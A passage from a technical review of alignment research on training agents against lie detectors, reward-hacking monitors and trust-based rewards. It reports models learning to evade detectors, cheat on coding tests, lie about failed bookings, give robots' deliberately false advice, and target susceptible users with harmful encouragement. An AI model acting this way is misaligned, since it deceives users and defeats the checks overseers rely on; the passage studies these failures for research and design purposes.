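where G is the gain in true reward over the base policy and G′ the gain in proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations, and r is the correlation. The term χ² measures how far the agent has moved from the base policy. To calculate it, take each thing the trained agent does, divide its frequency by its frequency under the base policy, average these ratios over the trained agent's behaviour, and subtract 1.

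Suppose r is 0.9. If the agent has become twice as likely to do the things it now does, χ² is 1, and a proxy gain of 0.5 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of about 0.07. If it now does only something that the base policy did 2% of the time, χ² is 49, and the proxy must rise by more than 3 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any true gain.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested restrictions of this kind in five environments, none of which involved betrayal. In a traffic simulator, automated cars trained with average speed as a proxy reward reached a median true reward of −57,380, compared with −2,280 for the base policy. The best restriction raised the median to −1,150. For a trust penalty, the base policy also has to be reasonably trustworthy, because the formula guarantees only an improvement on it.

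### Training language models with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested how good a detector has to be. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. An answer counted as deceptive only if it directly contradicted the background. In one example, a finance chief asks a company's AI system whether anything has gone wrong, and the system either admits or denies a recent failure recorded in its log.

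Cundy and Gleave trained the lie detector, a simple classifier on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. The setting imitates a company that has cheap reviewers who are easily fooled and expensive reviewers who are not, and that has an expensive reviewer check every answer the detector flags. The rewards were 2 for a lie that the detector missed, 1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a lie that it caught.

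A false alarm does not reduce the model's reward here, because the expensive reviewer recognises the answer as true. If the detector has a hit rate of q, a lie earns 2 − 3q on average, which is less than the truth earns whenever q exceeds one third. Even a poor detector should therefore make the model honest if the model cannot predict which lies the detector will miss.

The models needed a much better detector. Cundy and Gleave used two training algorithms. With GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. With DPO, the model learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers and writes none of its own during training. A judge based on GPT-4o, which agreed with human labels 91% of the time, then assessed the trained models. The table shows the results for three of them. The original model lied in 22% of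 its answers.

| Algorithm | Detector's hit rate in training | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Under GRPO, the share of lies jumped to over 85% once the hit rate fell below about 75%, and the detector used in training missed nearly all of them. Under DPO, the share rose gradually and stayed under 25% at realistic hit rates. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. A GRPO model tries several answers and gets a score for each, which helps it learn what the detector misses. The gap between the simple threshold of one third and the observed one of about three quarters suggests how much the model gains from being able to choose its answers.

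Keeping the model closer to its starting point also favoured honesty. GRPO penalises departures from a reference model, and a coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. When the detector's hit rate was about 70%, models with β below 0.05 gave undetected deceptive answers around 90% of the time, and deception fell towards zero as β increased. At a hit rate of 91%, β mattered much less. The result agrees with Laidlaw and colleagues' argument for staying near a base policy, though the reference model here was already fairly honest. Cundy and Gleave point out that developers of large reasoning models are using smaller and smaller values of β.

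In a further test, the detector's verdict was final, so a false alarm reduced the reward for a true answer to −1. This is closer to an ordinary trust penalty. Most models were honest at hit rates of 80–90%, but deception increased again between 90% and 100%, where the detector raised many more false alarms. Average rewards do not explain the increase, since with a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the truth earns 0.8 and a lie earns −0.97. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the false alarms gave the model extra information about what the detector responds to. The evidence is weak, because one unusually deceptive model accounts for part of the increase.

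The experiment leaves out task performance, because the answers differed only in whether they were true. Models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size. Lies are easier to detect from larger models' activations, but larger models may also need fewer examples to learn a detector's weaknesses.

### Penalising flagged answers or discarding them

A designer can also remove flagged answers from training, a method called *screening*, so that the model learns nothing from them. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared screening with penalties on Qwen3-4B, another small language model. They repeated each experiment ten times, with the training data in a different order each time.

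Wong and colleagues gave the model programming problems in their main environment, where a flaw let it collect the reward for a correct solution without solving them. To detect this cheating, they used either a *probe* on the model's activations or a *judge*, a larger language model that read its answers. When they simply subtracted reward for flagged answers, most runs still ended in cheating. In these experiments, as in Cundy and Gleave's, some models learned to keep misbehaving in ways the detector missed.

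To test whether accuracy was the problem, the researchers built artificial detectors that received the correct label and reversed it at random in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. Because random errors follow no pattern, a model cannot learn to exploit them, and they only weaken the penalty by the factor q − f. The artificial detectors with 90% and 70% accuracy matched or outperformed probes and judges that were at least as accurate before training.

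With the 70% detector, the penalty was too small to make honesty the better choice. Working code earned 0.5, passing the tests earned another 3, and the penalty was 3. The model could solve about 35% of the problems honestly. With 90% accuracy, cheating earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average, and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. With 70% accuracy, cheating earns 1.4 and an honest attempt earns 0.65. If the realistic detectors did no better than the 70% detector, their accuracy before training was a poor guide to their usefulness.

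Screening has a different weakness. It slows the growth of betrayal but doesn't make betrayal earn less than honesty. In the prisoner's dilemma, where honesty earns 3 and an unpenalised betrayal earns 4, a penalty of 3 with a hit rate of 0.9 lowers the average reward for betrayal to 4 − 2.7 = 1.3. Screening with the same hit rate removes nine betrayals in ten from the training data, but the rest still earn 4, so training reinforces them.

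The advantage of screening is that a discarded answer doesn't directly teach the model how to lower the detector's score. In the programming environment, screening with a probe eliminated the measured shift in activations that made the probe less accurate. In some runs, the model still cheated by exploiting errors the probe had made from the start. Screening with judges brought no benefit.

Wong and colleagues also varied the size and frequency of the penalty. Fewer runs ended in cheating when the detector contributed a larger share of the reward (a correlation of −0.65), but models trained against probes then adapted to the probes somewhat more. Small or infrequent penalties did not stop the cheating. When they doubled the penalty and made it rise with the probe's score, 40% of runs ended up giving only wrong answers. This resembles the agent that stops dealing with its partner when the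 penalty is too large, except that here the model gave up the task to avoid the detector's penalty.

The model also cheated less when honest work was rewarded more often. Without a detector, every run ended in cheating on the hardest problems, where the model's initial success rate was 20%. On an easier set, where its initial success rate was 49%, cheating was the outcome in 60% of runs.

The researchers then applied these lessons to two tasks closer to a breach of trust. In one, the model answered medical questions from patients who suggested a diagnosis, and it could earn part of the reward by agreeing with a wrong suggestion. The improved designs flagged more answers, included easier questions, and used either a stronger judge or screening with a probe. Compared with using no detector, the probe design reduced agreement with wrong suggestions by 22.4% and the judge design by 23.2%, with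 little or no drop in correct answers.

In the other task, the model wrote short biographies and could get more reward by inventing facts. The improved judge reduced invention by 86.2%, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9%. The probe had caught 68% of the bad answers in its training data but only about 30% of those that appeared as the model learned to invent facts. All these results come from one small model in environments where the researchers knew exactly what counted as cheating.

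### Repairing or checking the detector

Pittaras proposed giving the detector more information, such as the recent history of play, and removing irrelevant features. The betrayal label depends only on the message and the location of the food. A detector that lacks either has to rely on clues that merely tend to accompany betrayal. For example, if liars in the data had usually eaten well, the detector might penalise an honest agent for being well fed. Adding the missing fact and removing the misleading clue would both help.

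Choosing the relevant features in advance is difficult in a language model. Cundy and Gleave built a second lie detector from 1,598 features of the model's activations whose descriptions contained words such as "lie" or "deceit". This detector scored a random lie above a random truth 90.3% of the time, compared with 99.3% for the detector that used the raw activations. The preselected features did worse even with only 300 training examples, where prior knowledge should help most. Cundy and Gleave did not report whether the weaker detector would have been harder to game.

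The evidence for using larger detectors is stronger. Wong and colleagues compared four judges that performed about equally well before training. The more capable judges lost less accuracy during training. The model solved 19.4% of test problems after training with the strongest judge, and 12.7% after training with the standard one. Letting judges reason before answering improved one and made another worse.

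Retraining the detector on the agent's latest behaviour addresses the shift. In the earlier calculation, a sample of 100 breaches would contain about 2 of the missed kind at the start and 54 after 10 stages, so the missed kind becomes easier to learn as it does more harm. But someone still has to label the breaches correctly, including those the old detector classified as honest.

Wong and colleagues tried a single update of this kind. They trained a new probe on the cheating answers from three earlier runs and repeated those runs with it. None of the repeated runs ended in cheating, and the model did not adapt to the probe. The new probe also suppressed cheating in seven runs with the data in a different order, but there the model adapted to it about as much as to an ordinary probe. Misconduct can therefore be rare even as the detector becomes less reliable. Neither study tested a detector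 that is retrained continually as the agent learns.

Cundy and Gleave recommend a held-out audit, which uses a check that plays no part in the reward, whenever a detector influences training. In their most deceptive GRPO example, many lies scored below the detector's threshold but well above true answers, so a lower threshold could still have exposed the model, though with more false alarms.

A second detector may share the first one's errors. When Wong and colleagues' standard judge lost 43% of its accuracy in three training runs, three other judges that the model had never trained against lost between 30% and 34% of theirs on the same answers. So using another language model to score the house seller trained by Abdulhai and colleagues would be a weaker check than asking human buyers what they had come to believe.

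An audit should concentrate on unflagged behaviour, because training shifts breaches towards those the detector misses. If 5% of unflagged messages are breaches, an auditor who can recognise a breach on inspection has about a 95% chance of finding at least one by checking 60 of them at random. The audit results must also not be used to select agents. If a designer trains many agents and keeps only those that pass, the selection favours agents whose breaches the auditor misses, just as training favours breaches that the detector misses.

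## What happens when the reward tracks a human partner's trust?

A designer who can't train a reliable detector of breaches could instead reward the agent when the partner's trust rises and penalize it when trust falls, so that nobody has to label breaches. But the agent can then gain reward by winning trust it doesn't deserve. Most research on this method concerns robots that advise or assist a person, and much of it relies on a mathematical model of how that person's trust changes.

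### A model of trust built from successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe a person's trust in a robot with two running totals, α for good experience and β for bad. Each success adds an amount w_s to α, and each failure adds w_f to β. The predicted trust is

trust = α / (α + β).

The two totals define a Beta distribution, a curve that gives the probability of each level of trust between 0 and 1, and the formula gives its average. For most people w_f is larger than w_s, so a failure usually lowers trust more than a success raises it. If α is 100, β is 50, w_s is 10 and w_f is 20, trust starts at 0.67. One success would raise it to 0.69, while one failure would instead lower it to 0.59.

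As the totals grow, each new experience matters less, and trust settles at

r × w_s / (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f),

where r is the robot's reliability, the share of tasks it gets right. With the same weights, a robot that is right 90% of the time ends up with a trust of 0.82, and one that is right 70% of the time with 0.54. People who weigh failures more heavily therefore trust a robot less than its reliability would justify.

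Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who searched for threats with the help of four simulated drones and reported their trust after each of 100 trials. The model's predictions had a root-mean-square error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, significantly lower than earlier models' errors.

The model has two drawbacks for a designer who wants to penalise falls in trust. First, a long good record reduces the penalty. If α were 1,000 and β 500, the same failure would lower trust by 0.009 instead of 0.08, so a penalty proportional to the fall would be about a ninth as large. In Trust-MARL, by contrast, the latest action always has the same weight. Second, the model does not distinguish between a robot that fails by accident and one that fails on purpose.

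### When more trust means worse teamwork

Even a robot with no incentive to exploit people may do its task better if they trust it less. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) studied a robot arm clearing three bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Whenever the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or move the object themselves.

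| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot succeeds** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Robot fails** | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| **Person steps in** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot could not observe trust directly, so it estimated trust from events such as its own successes and the person's interventions. It made this estimate with a model fitted to 222 people's responses and used it to plan ahead. In the first experiments the robot never failed, so any intervention wasted reward. The trust-aware robot started with the bottles, where people risked little by letting it try, and left the glass until last. A robot that ignored trust started with the glass.

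Chen and colleagues tested the two robots with 201 people online, who watched videos, and 20 people in a laboratory. The trust-aware robot earned significantly more reward in both settings. Online, people stepped in 54% less often when it reached for the can and 31% less often when it reached for the glass. In the laboratory, the reductions were 100% and 71%. Average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots, so the benefit came from people trusting the robot enough when it reached for the glass.

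Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time. Letting this robot try yields an average reward of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, so the person should step in, but won't if they trust the robot too much. The researchers allowed the robot to fail deliberately and reduced the reward for a bottle to 0.3. A robot that planned for task reward first reached for the can to find out how much the person trusted it. If the person let it continue, it fumbled the bottles on purpose and then reached for the glass, by which time the person was likely to intervene. Failing on all three bottles loses at most 0.9, so it raises the average total reward if it makes the person at least about 12 percentage points more likely to take over the glass.

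A robot that planned only for trust did the reverse, starting with the glass, when trust was lowest and the person was most likely to step in before anything broke. Over 10,000 runs, its average reward was −1.65, compared with −1.36 for the robot that planned for the task. Both scores come from simulated people, although Chen and colleagues fitted the simulation to real responses.

Penalizing the robot when trust falls would discourage its deliberate fumbles and leave the person too confident that it can handle the glass. But the fumbles also mislead the person into thinking the robot can't handle bottles. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a single number for trust may be too crude. A person with separate expectations for bottles and glasses could learn how well the robot handles each.

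### False advice for people who distrust the robot

Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, found a more troubling way for a robot to profit from low trust. They simulated a person and a robot searching 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site and advises the person whether to put on heavy protective gear. Adding up injury and lost time, with the weights that the researchers chose, gives these costs:

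| | Person wears gear | Person goes without |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat present** | 61 | 110 |
| **No threat** | 50 | 6 |

The simulated person follows the robot's advice with a probability equal to their trust, and otherwise does the opposite. Suppose trust is 0.2 and the robot is sure that a site is safe. If it truthfully advises against wearing the gear, the person wears it anyway 80% of the time, and the average cost is 41.2. If it falsely advises wearing the gear, the person goes without it 80% of the time, and the average cost is 14.8.

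The person then finds no threat and counts the advice as a failure, so trust falls further and the person's reaction to the next piece of advice becomes easier to predict. Trust near 0.5 is least useful to the robot because the person's reaction is close to random. From there, the robot prefers to lower trust, since failures change trust faster than successes do.

To prevent this, Guo and colleagues added a bonus whenever the robot's advice matched the facts. The bonus was about 30 at the first site, 6 at the fifth and 0.04 at the last. An honest robot can earn it at every site, so this bonus doesn't reward breaking and repairing trust the way a bonus given only for increases in trust can.

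The table shows the results of 10,000 runs per condition for a robot with accurate sensors that expects people to do the opposite of advice they distrust. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Starting trust | What the person really does with distrusted advice | Mission score without bonus | Mission score with bonus | Final trust without bonus | Final trust with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | The opposite | −768 | −833 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
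| 0.67 | The opposite | −798 | −801 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 0.33 | Ignores it and uses own judgement | −809 | −763 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 0.67 | Ignores it and uses own judgement | −716 | −698 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

If a person starts out trusting the robot, the bonus barely worsens the mission score. If a person distrusts the robot and does the opposite of what it advises, the bonus makes the score about 8% worse and only brings trust back to roughly where it started.

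The Beta model gives an estimate of how much false advice remained. The 2021 paper swaps the cases for success and failure in the model's update. With the correct update, the final trust of 0.22 implies that the robot's advice was right at only about 4 of the 15 sites, and the final trust of 0.35 with the bonus implies about 8. An honest robot would be right at about 11 sites and reach a trust of 0.48. It would still be wrong at some sites because even an exact danger level leaves some doubt about whether a threat is present. The bonus therefore seems to have removed only part of the false advice. It had no effect at the last site, where the robot still gave false advice to people who distrusted it.

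These results depend heavily on the assumption about how people react to advice they distrust. Psychologists have reported reverse psychology between people, but Guo and colleagues did not test whether people respond to robots this way. When the robot's model instead assumed that distrustful people use their own judgement, the robot gained nothing by misleading them, even without a bonus. If people did use their own judgement, this robot scored −711 from a starting trust of 0.33, while a robot with the bonus that wrongly assumed they would do the opposite scored −763, so an accurate model of the person helped more than the bonus. But when people did do the opposite, the robot that assumed they would use their own judgement scored −878.

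### Limiting what trust can cost

The 2021 study set the size of its bonus by judgement. In their 2023 paper on reward shaping, Guo and colleagues tried to choose the size so that the robot could lose no more than a fixed amount of task reward. They used a potential-based term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which can't change the best policy when the interaction goes on forever but can if it ends after N rounds.

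Let U(π) be the expected discounted task reward under policy π, and E_π[Φ_end] the expected potential of the final state. The intermediate potentials cancel, so the agent's total under the shaped reward is

U(π) + γᴺ E_π[Φ_end] − Φ(s₁).

Now let π* be the best policy for the task and π′ the best policy for the shaped reward. By definition, π′ has at least as high a shaped total as π*. Both start in the same state, so Φ(s₁) drops out of the comparison, and rearranging gives

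U(π*) − U(π′) ≤ γᴺ (E_π′[Φ_end] − E_π*[Φ_end]).

The left side is the task reward the agent gives up for trust. The designer can keep it below a chosen limit ε by ensuring that the highest and lowest possible final potentials differ by no more than ε/γᴺ.

The prisoner's dilemma shows the effect of the deadline. Suppose again that the partner always cooperates, one defection destroys its trust for good, and the potential is ten times its trust. With γ = 0.9 and no deadline, defection was better by 10. If the game ends after six rounds, constant defection earns 4.69 more from the game than cooperation, but the cooperator ends with trust worth 10 × 0.9⁶ = 5.31. The agent therefore does better to cooperate, and the 4.69 it gives up is within the theorem's limit of 5.31. With seven rounds, defection earns 5.22 more and the final trust is worth 4.78, so the agent defects. In a game of 20 rounds,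 the final trust is discounted so heavily that the designer would have to raise the weight on trust from 10 to more than 72 to make cooperation the better choice.

For the search mission, Guo and colleagues chose a potential proportional to α, the total of good experience. Over N sites α can grow by at most N × w_s, so limiting the loss to ε gives the added reward

F = [ε / (γᴺ × N × w_s)] × (γα′ − α),

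where α and α′ are the totals before and after a site. If the robot's advice is right at K sites, these rewards add up to

(ε/N) × K − c(1 − γᴺ) × α₁,

where c is the bracketed fraction in the previous formula and α₁ is the starting total. The second part doesn't depend on anything the robot does. The first pays ε/N for each correct piece of advice, or 20 per site if ε is 300 and there are 15 sites. The most the robot can earn this way is ε, so it never pays to sacrifice more than ε of task reward.

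Guo and colleagues designed this reward to make the robot seek trust, but β does not appear in it. In effect, the robot earns reward for giving correct advice. This works in the simulation because the simulated person's trust depends only on whether the advice was correct.

Guo and colleagues computed the best policy for four values of ε, again assuming that distrustful people do the opposite of what the robot advises. At the first site, the robot estimated a 6% chance of a threat, so honest advice was to go without gear. With ε at 0, the robot switched to false advice once trust fell below about 0.5. It was honest in more of the starting states with ε at 30, and in most of them with ε at 300. The loss of task reward stayed within ε each time.

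With large values of ε, the shaped reward made low-trust starting states look more valuable than high-trust ones. Guo and colleagues suggest that the robot has more trust left to gain there. The telescoping sum gives a more exact reason: the shaped total subtracts the starting potential. With ε = 300, 15 sites, γ = 0.9 and w_s = 10, the fixed part of the total is about −77 if α₁ is 10 and −386 if α₁ is 50. The difference of 309 is larger than everything the robot could earn by giving correct advice. This gives the robot no incentive to lose trust, because it cannot change where it started. But a company that used the shaped total to assign robots to customers would send them to the people who trusted them least, so the total is useless for comparing robots whose partners began with different levels of trust.

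### One shared reward

In both simulations by Guo and colleagues, and in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the person and the robot share one task reward. False advice to a distrustful person raises that reward, so it isn't a betrayal. It often isn't deception either, because by the behavioural definition it deceives only a person who follows it. Someone who hears "wear the gear", disbelieves it and goes without is acting as they would if they knew the site was safe.

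These studies therefore show that a trust term can stop a robot from manipulating someone for the team's benefit. They don't show whether the same term would restrain a robot that could gain at the person's expense. The bound on lost task reward still applies in that case, since the proof uses only the robot's own reward. But the bound also limits how much the robot will give up to avoid betraying the person, so the trust term cannot prevent a betrayal worth more than ε to the robot.

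### Aiming at the right level of trust

Trust is useful to a person only if the agent deserves it. Someone who completely trusts an unreliable robot won't step in when it is about to drop a glass, and a robot rewarded only for being trusted has no reason to correct that misplaced trust. Researchers call trust *calibrated* when it matches what the trusted party can and will do.

The 2023 framework by Guo and colleagues allows for this. The designer picks a target level t*, and chooses the potential so that the agent gains reward when trust moves towards t* and loses reward when it moves away. If γ is close to 1, a simple choice is

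Φ = −c × |trust − t*|,

where c sets the weight. With c = 10 and t* = 0.7, a fall in trust from 0.9 to 0.8 earns about 1, and a fall from 0.7 to 0.6 costs about 1.

Choosing t* is difficult because even the robot's actual reliability can be a poor target. Under the Beta model, if a person weighs failures twice as heavily as successes, their trust in a robot that is right 90% of the time will settle at 0.82. If t* is 0.9, the robot can close the remaining gap only by appearing better than it is, for example by hiding some of its failures. When trust is too high, the robot can earn reward by failing on purpose, like the one that fumbled the bottles. A robot that can talk could warn the person instead, but the formula doesn't reward the warning more than the fumble.

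Calibration could also help with hidden betrayal, which an ordinary trust-score penalty misses. If the designer sets t* from a record of the agent's actual behavior, a hidden breach lowers t* while trust stays the same, and the gap between them reduces the agent's reward. This requires the same accurate record as an ordinary penalty. An agent that betrays its partner openly and often would still avoid the calibration penalty once the partner has learned to expect nothing from it, so a calibration term would have to accompany a penalty for the breaches themselves.

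Some evidence suggests that giving people a more accurate understanding of a robot need not reduce their trust in it. *Getting to Know One Another* (2020) describes a planning method in which a robot and a person correct their beliefs about each other's intentions and abilities. Both team performance and trust increased in its experiments.

### What raises trust in real people

Experiments with people show that trust depends on more than whether a robot succeeds. In a study of delivery robots, *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), a long explanation was the most effective way to repair trust that was already low, but denying a failure was the most effective way to prevent a loss of trust after it. A robot that loses reward whenever trust falls would therefore learn to lie by denying its failures, if denial is among its options.

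Apologies can also restore trust without any improvement in performance. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), participants rated their trust in a robot after a scripted failure and again after an apology. The robot's expressions mostly repaired trust in a delivery task and partly repaired it in an information-gathering task. Pessimistic participants cared more about seeing the robot correct the error, and willingness to give it further work dropped after as few as two errors.

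People also differ in how their trust changes. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, found three groups among people who worked with a robot that advised them. "Bayesian decision makers" and "oscillators" expected more of the robot than "disbelievers" did, and oscillators were more frustrated than Bayesian decision makers. A reward based on trust would therefore depend on the partner's temperament as well as the robot's behavior.

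A robot can raise trust substantially by adopting a person's priorities. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), 24 students each completed three missions of 40 sites, in which they had to weigh a soldier's health against time. One version of the robot kept its own fixed weights for health and time, while another inferred each student's weights from their choices and adopted them.

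| Average result | Fixed priorities | Student's priorities |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust during the mission (0 to 1)** | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| **Trust at the end (0 to 1)** | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| **Times the student followed the advice, out of 40** | 28.2 | 35.6 |
| **Team performance (0 to 100)** | 45.9 | 51.6 |

The differences in trust and agreement were statistically significant, but the difference in performance was not. A third version learned the student's priorities without adopting them, and gained little more trust than the first (0.45). Bhat and colleagues suggest that performance changed little because the display gave students enough information to decide for themselves. The robot seems to have gained trust largely by recommending what students would have done anyway. That may be what a good assistant should do, although the researchers point out that a person's priorities aren't always the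 best for the task.

Their earlier paper on 12 students, *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023), concludes that designers can leave out the trust bonus if the robot shares people's priorities and people fall back on their own judgement when they distrust its advice. Under those conditions, the robot gains nothing by manipulating their trust. This agrees with the 2021 simulation, in which the false advice disappeared when the assumption of reverse psychology was removed.

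People and robots have competing interests when both want the same stretch of road. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, studied repeated merging between an automated car and a human driver. Drivers who learn that a car always gives way stop making room for it. Earlier controllers prevented this by behaving unpredictably, which made people trust them less. The new controller minimises

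β × (cost of lost influence) + (1 − β) × (cost of lost trust),

where β, unrelated to the total in the Beta model, is a weight between 0 and 1. The first cost rises as the driver comes to see the car as easy to exploit, and the second rises when the car behaves erratically. A separate constraint protects immediate task performance. In a study with human drivers, the controller performed about as well as the unpredictable ones and earned significantly more trust.

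The trust cost in this controller measures the car's own conduct, so the car can reduce it only by driving more predictably, not by charming or deceiving the driver. But predictable driving is only one part of being trustworthy, and the car plans its moves from a model of the driver instead of learning a policy from reward.

*Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) presents a model that predicts from a person's behaviour, such as body language, which robot movements they will trust. It proposes using the model to adjust the robot's speed and distance automatically. If the reward used this estimate of trust, the robot could exploit errors in it, just as an agent can exploit errors in a breach detector.

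### Learning whom to manipulate

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give developers of language models many partner judgements. A rating reflects how the partner sees the agent, as trust does, but the two aren't the same. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when ratings become the reward. They repeatedly collected conversations between Llama-3-8B-Instruct and simulated users, and used KTO to train the model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played the users and gave the ratings, except in one setting where a different model gave the ratings.

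In one setting, users asked the model to book a restaurant or a trip, but the booking system returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give low ratings when the model mentioned the error. After training, the model told users that the booking had succeeded, talked them out of booking, or carried on as if there had been no error. These are hidden breaches, and the ratings reward them because users don't yet know about the error.

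In another setting, users talked about personal problems, and some gave high ratings when the model encouraged a harmful wish. To please these users, the model learned to endorse drug use and violence. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users open to such manipulation and gave the model notes on each user's character. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to the susceptible 2% and appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. In one test, it received the same message twice, about losing one's temper at work and at home, with different notes on the user each time. It urged the user described as independent to look for the causes of the anger, and told the one described as gullible that his staff and family were to blame.

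Under a reward that tracks trust, the best policy treats users differently, because each group gives its highest ratings to different answers. The harm is easy to miss in average trust, which would rise by only 0.008 if manipulation raised the trust of 2% of users from 0.5 to 0.9.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies:

- **Adding safety data.** They mixed examples of harmless conduct into the training, up to three-quarters of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests.
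- **Filtering the conversations.** A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations that it judged harmful. This often helped. In the booking task, though, it stopped the model from lying about bookings and led it to discourage users from booking at all, which the filter caught less often. Using the flagged conversations as negative examples, which works much like a penalty, was not clearly better than discarding them.

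Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the problem. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original.

The users in these experiments were simulated, and their ratings may be more extreme than real people's. Williams and colleagues reply that the ratings only need to be realistic for a small minority of users, since the model can learn to single them out. Their model was also small, and they expect more powerful training methods to make the manipulation more effective.

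An audit can find targeted manipulation only if it includes the people the model targets. If the model manipulates 2% of users, a random sample of 60 real conversations has about a 70% chance of containing a case, and a 95% chance requires 149 conversations. A test set of any size may contain no cases if it lacks the notes that mark users as susceptible.

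## Can agents deter betrayal by penalising one another?

A designer can let agents penalise each other instead of writing a rule for breaches or asking partners for ratings. A *peer penalty* is a deduction that one agent makes from another's reward. The partner may notice breaches that the training system never records. For example, an agent that walks to an empty site can detect that its directions were wrong. Peer penalties also need no central monitor to watch every pair of agents, but they don't penalise betrayals that the partner never discovers.

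In simulations, peer penalties have often produced cooperation where ordinary learners failed to cooperate. In each case, however, the designers let agents punish without losing reward, let them gain reward by punishing, or built them so that they could not stop punishing.

### Who pays for punishment?

Punishing usually lowers the punisher's own reward, as when a driver loses time by blocking a car that has just cut in. Suppose one member of a group of five stops contributing, which lowers the reward of each of the other four by 0.5. One of them can give up 1 to penalise the free-rider and make it contribute again. The four then regain 2 in total, but the punisher regains only 0.5 of the 1 it gave up. Each of the four does better to leave the punishing to someone else, so punishment has the same free-rider problem it was meant to solve.

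With only two agents, neither can leave the penalising to someone else, but a learning agent may still stop doing it. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that gives up 1 unit of reward to penalise each defection earns −1 a round instead of 0 while its partner keeps defecting. If the partner eventually learns to cooperate, the agent will earn 3 a round. But an ordinary learner has no model of how its partner learns, so it may stop before the penalties have any effect.

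Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien (2021), in *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, removed the cost by letting the punisher keep the fine. In each round, an agent chooses its own move and may also name a move that it will penalise. If its partner makes the named move, the fine passes from the partner's reward to the agent's:

- punisher's reward = r + fine
- offender's reward = r − fine

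In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 and a fine of 2, if both agents defect and both name defection, each pays 2, receives 2 and ends up with 1. An agent that switches to cooperation while still naming defection gets 0 from the game and 2 from the other agent's fine, so it ends up with 2. Mutual defection is therefore not an equilibrium, although it was one under the designer's penalty for defecting on a cooperator.

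The transfer also gives agents a reason to fine cooperation. Two cooperators that both fine defection earn 3 each, but if one of them fines cooperation instead, it earns 5. Schmid and colleagues found no stable equilibrium in their version of the game, yet the learning agents settled on cooperation. The researchers think the steady reduction in random moves during training may explain this.

The method was tested on Q-learning agents over 4,000 rounds, with results averaged over 100 runs. The agents in the two-player games had no information about earlier rounds, so they could not have learned to retaliate. In the prisoner's dilemma, pairs without fines ended up defecting against each other in some runs, while pairs with a fine of 2 consistently cooperated after about 500 rounds. Fines also raised rewards close to the maximum in Chicken. They made little difference in Stag Hunt, where the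 agents already did nearly as well as possible.

The researchers then tested groups of 32, 64 and 128 agents in a public goods game. Each agent saw what share of the group had cooperated in the previous round and was randomly paired with another agent it could fine. With fines, over 90% of agents cooperated at every group size, whereas cooperation was low and unstable without them.

It is unclear how large the fines were compared with the gain from defecting. The fines for 64 agents ranged from 50 to 160. Under the printed reward formula, an agent gains less than 1 by defecting. But the same formula limits the total reward of 32 agents to 32, while the paper plots that total on a scale that runs to 1,000.

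With 64 agents and a fine of 160, about 50 agents learned to cooperate and fine defectors. About 10 others cooperated but kept fining other cooperators, and about 4 defected and fined cooperators. The researchers had intended punishing to be profitable, and it was. In a separate test with 16 agents, those that could impose fines earned more than those that could not, regardless of how many of each there were.

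### Stopping when punishment fails

In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) call it "clearly unrealistic" to assume that punishers gain from punishing. This objection matters most if rewards represent real resources, because a designer who trains simulated agents can move reward between them freely. In their method, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation (APC), the punisher loses some reward each time it penalises another agent, and agents try to avoid imposing penalties that achieve nothing.

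Each agent first learns what counts as a defection by training a neural network, the *defection predictor*, to identify which of another agent's possible actions would harm it most. The predictor takes in what the agent can see and what the remaining agents are doing. Training rewards the predictor for giving high probability to actions that lower the agent's own reward, with a small bonus for spreading probability across actions. The predictor stays fixed after training. If the other agent has five possible actions, any action the predictor gives a probability above one in five counts as a defection.

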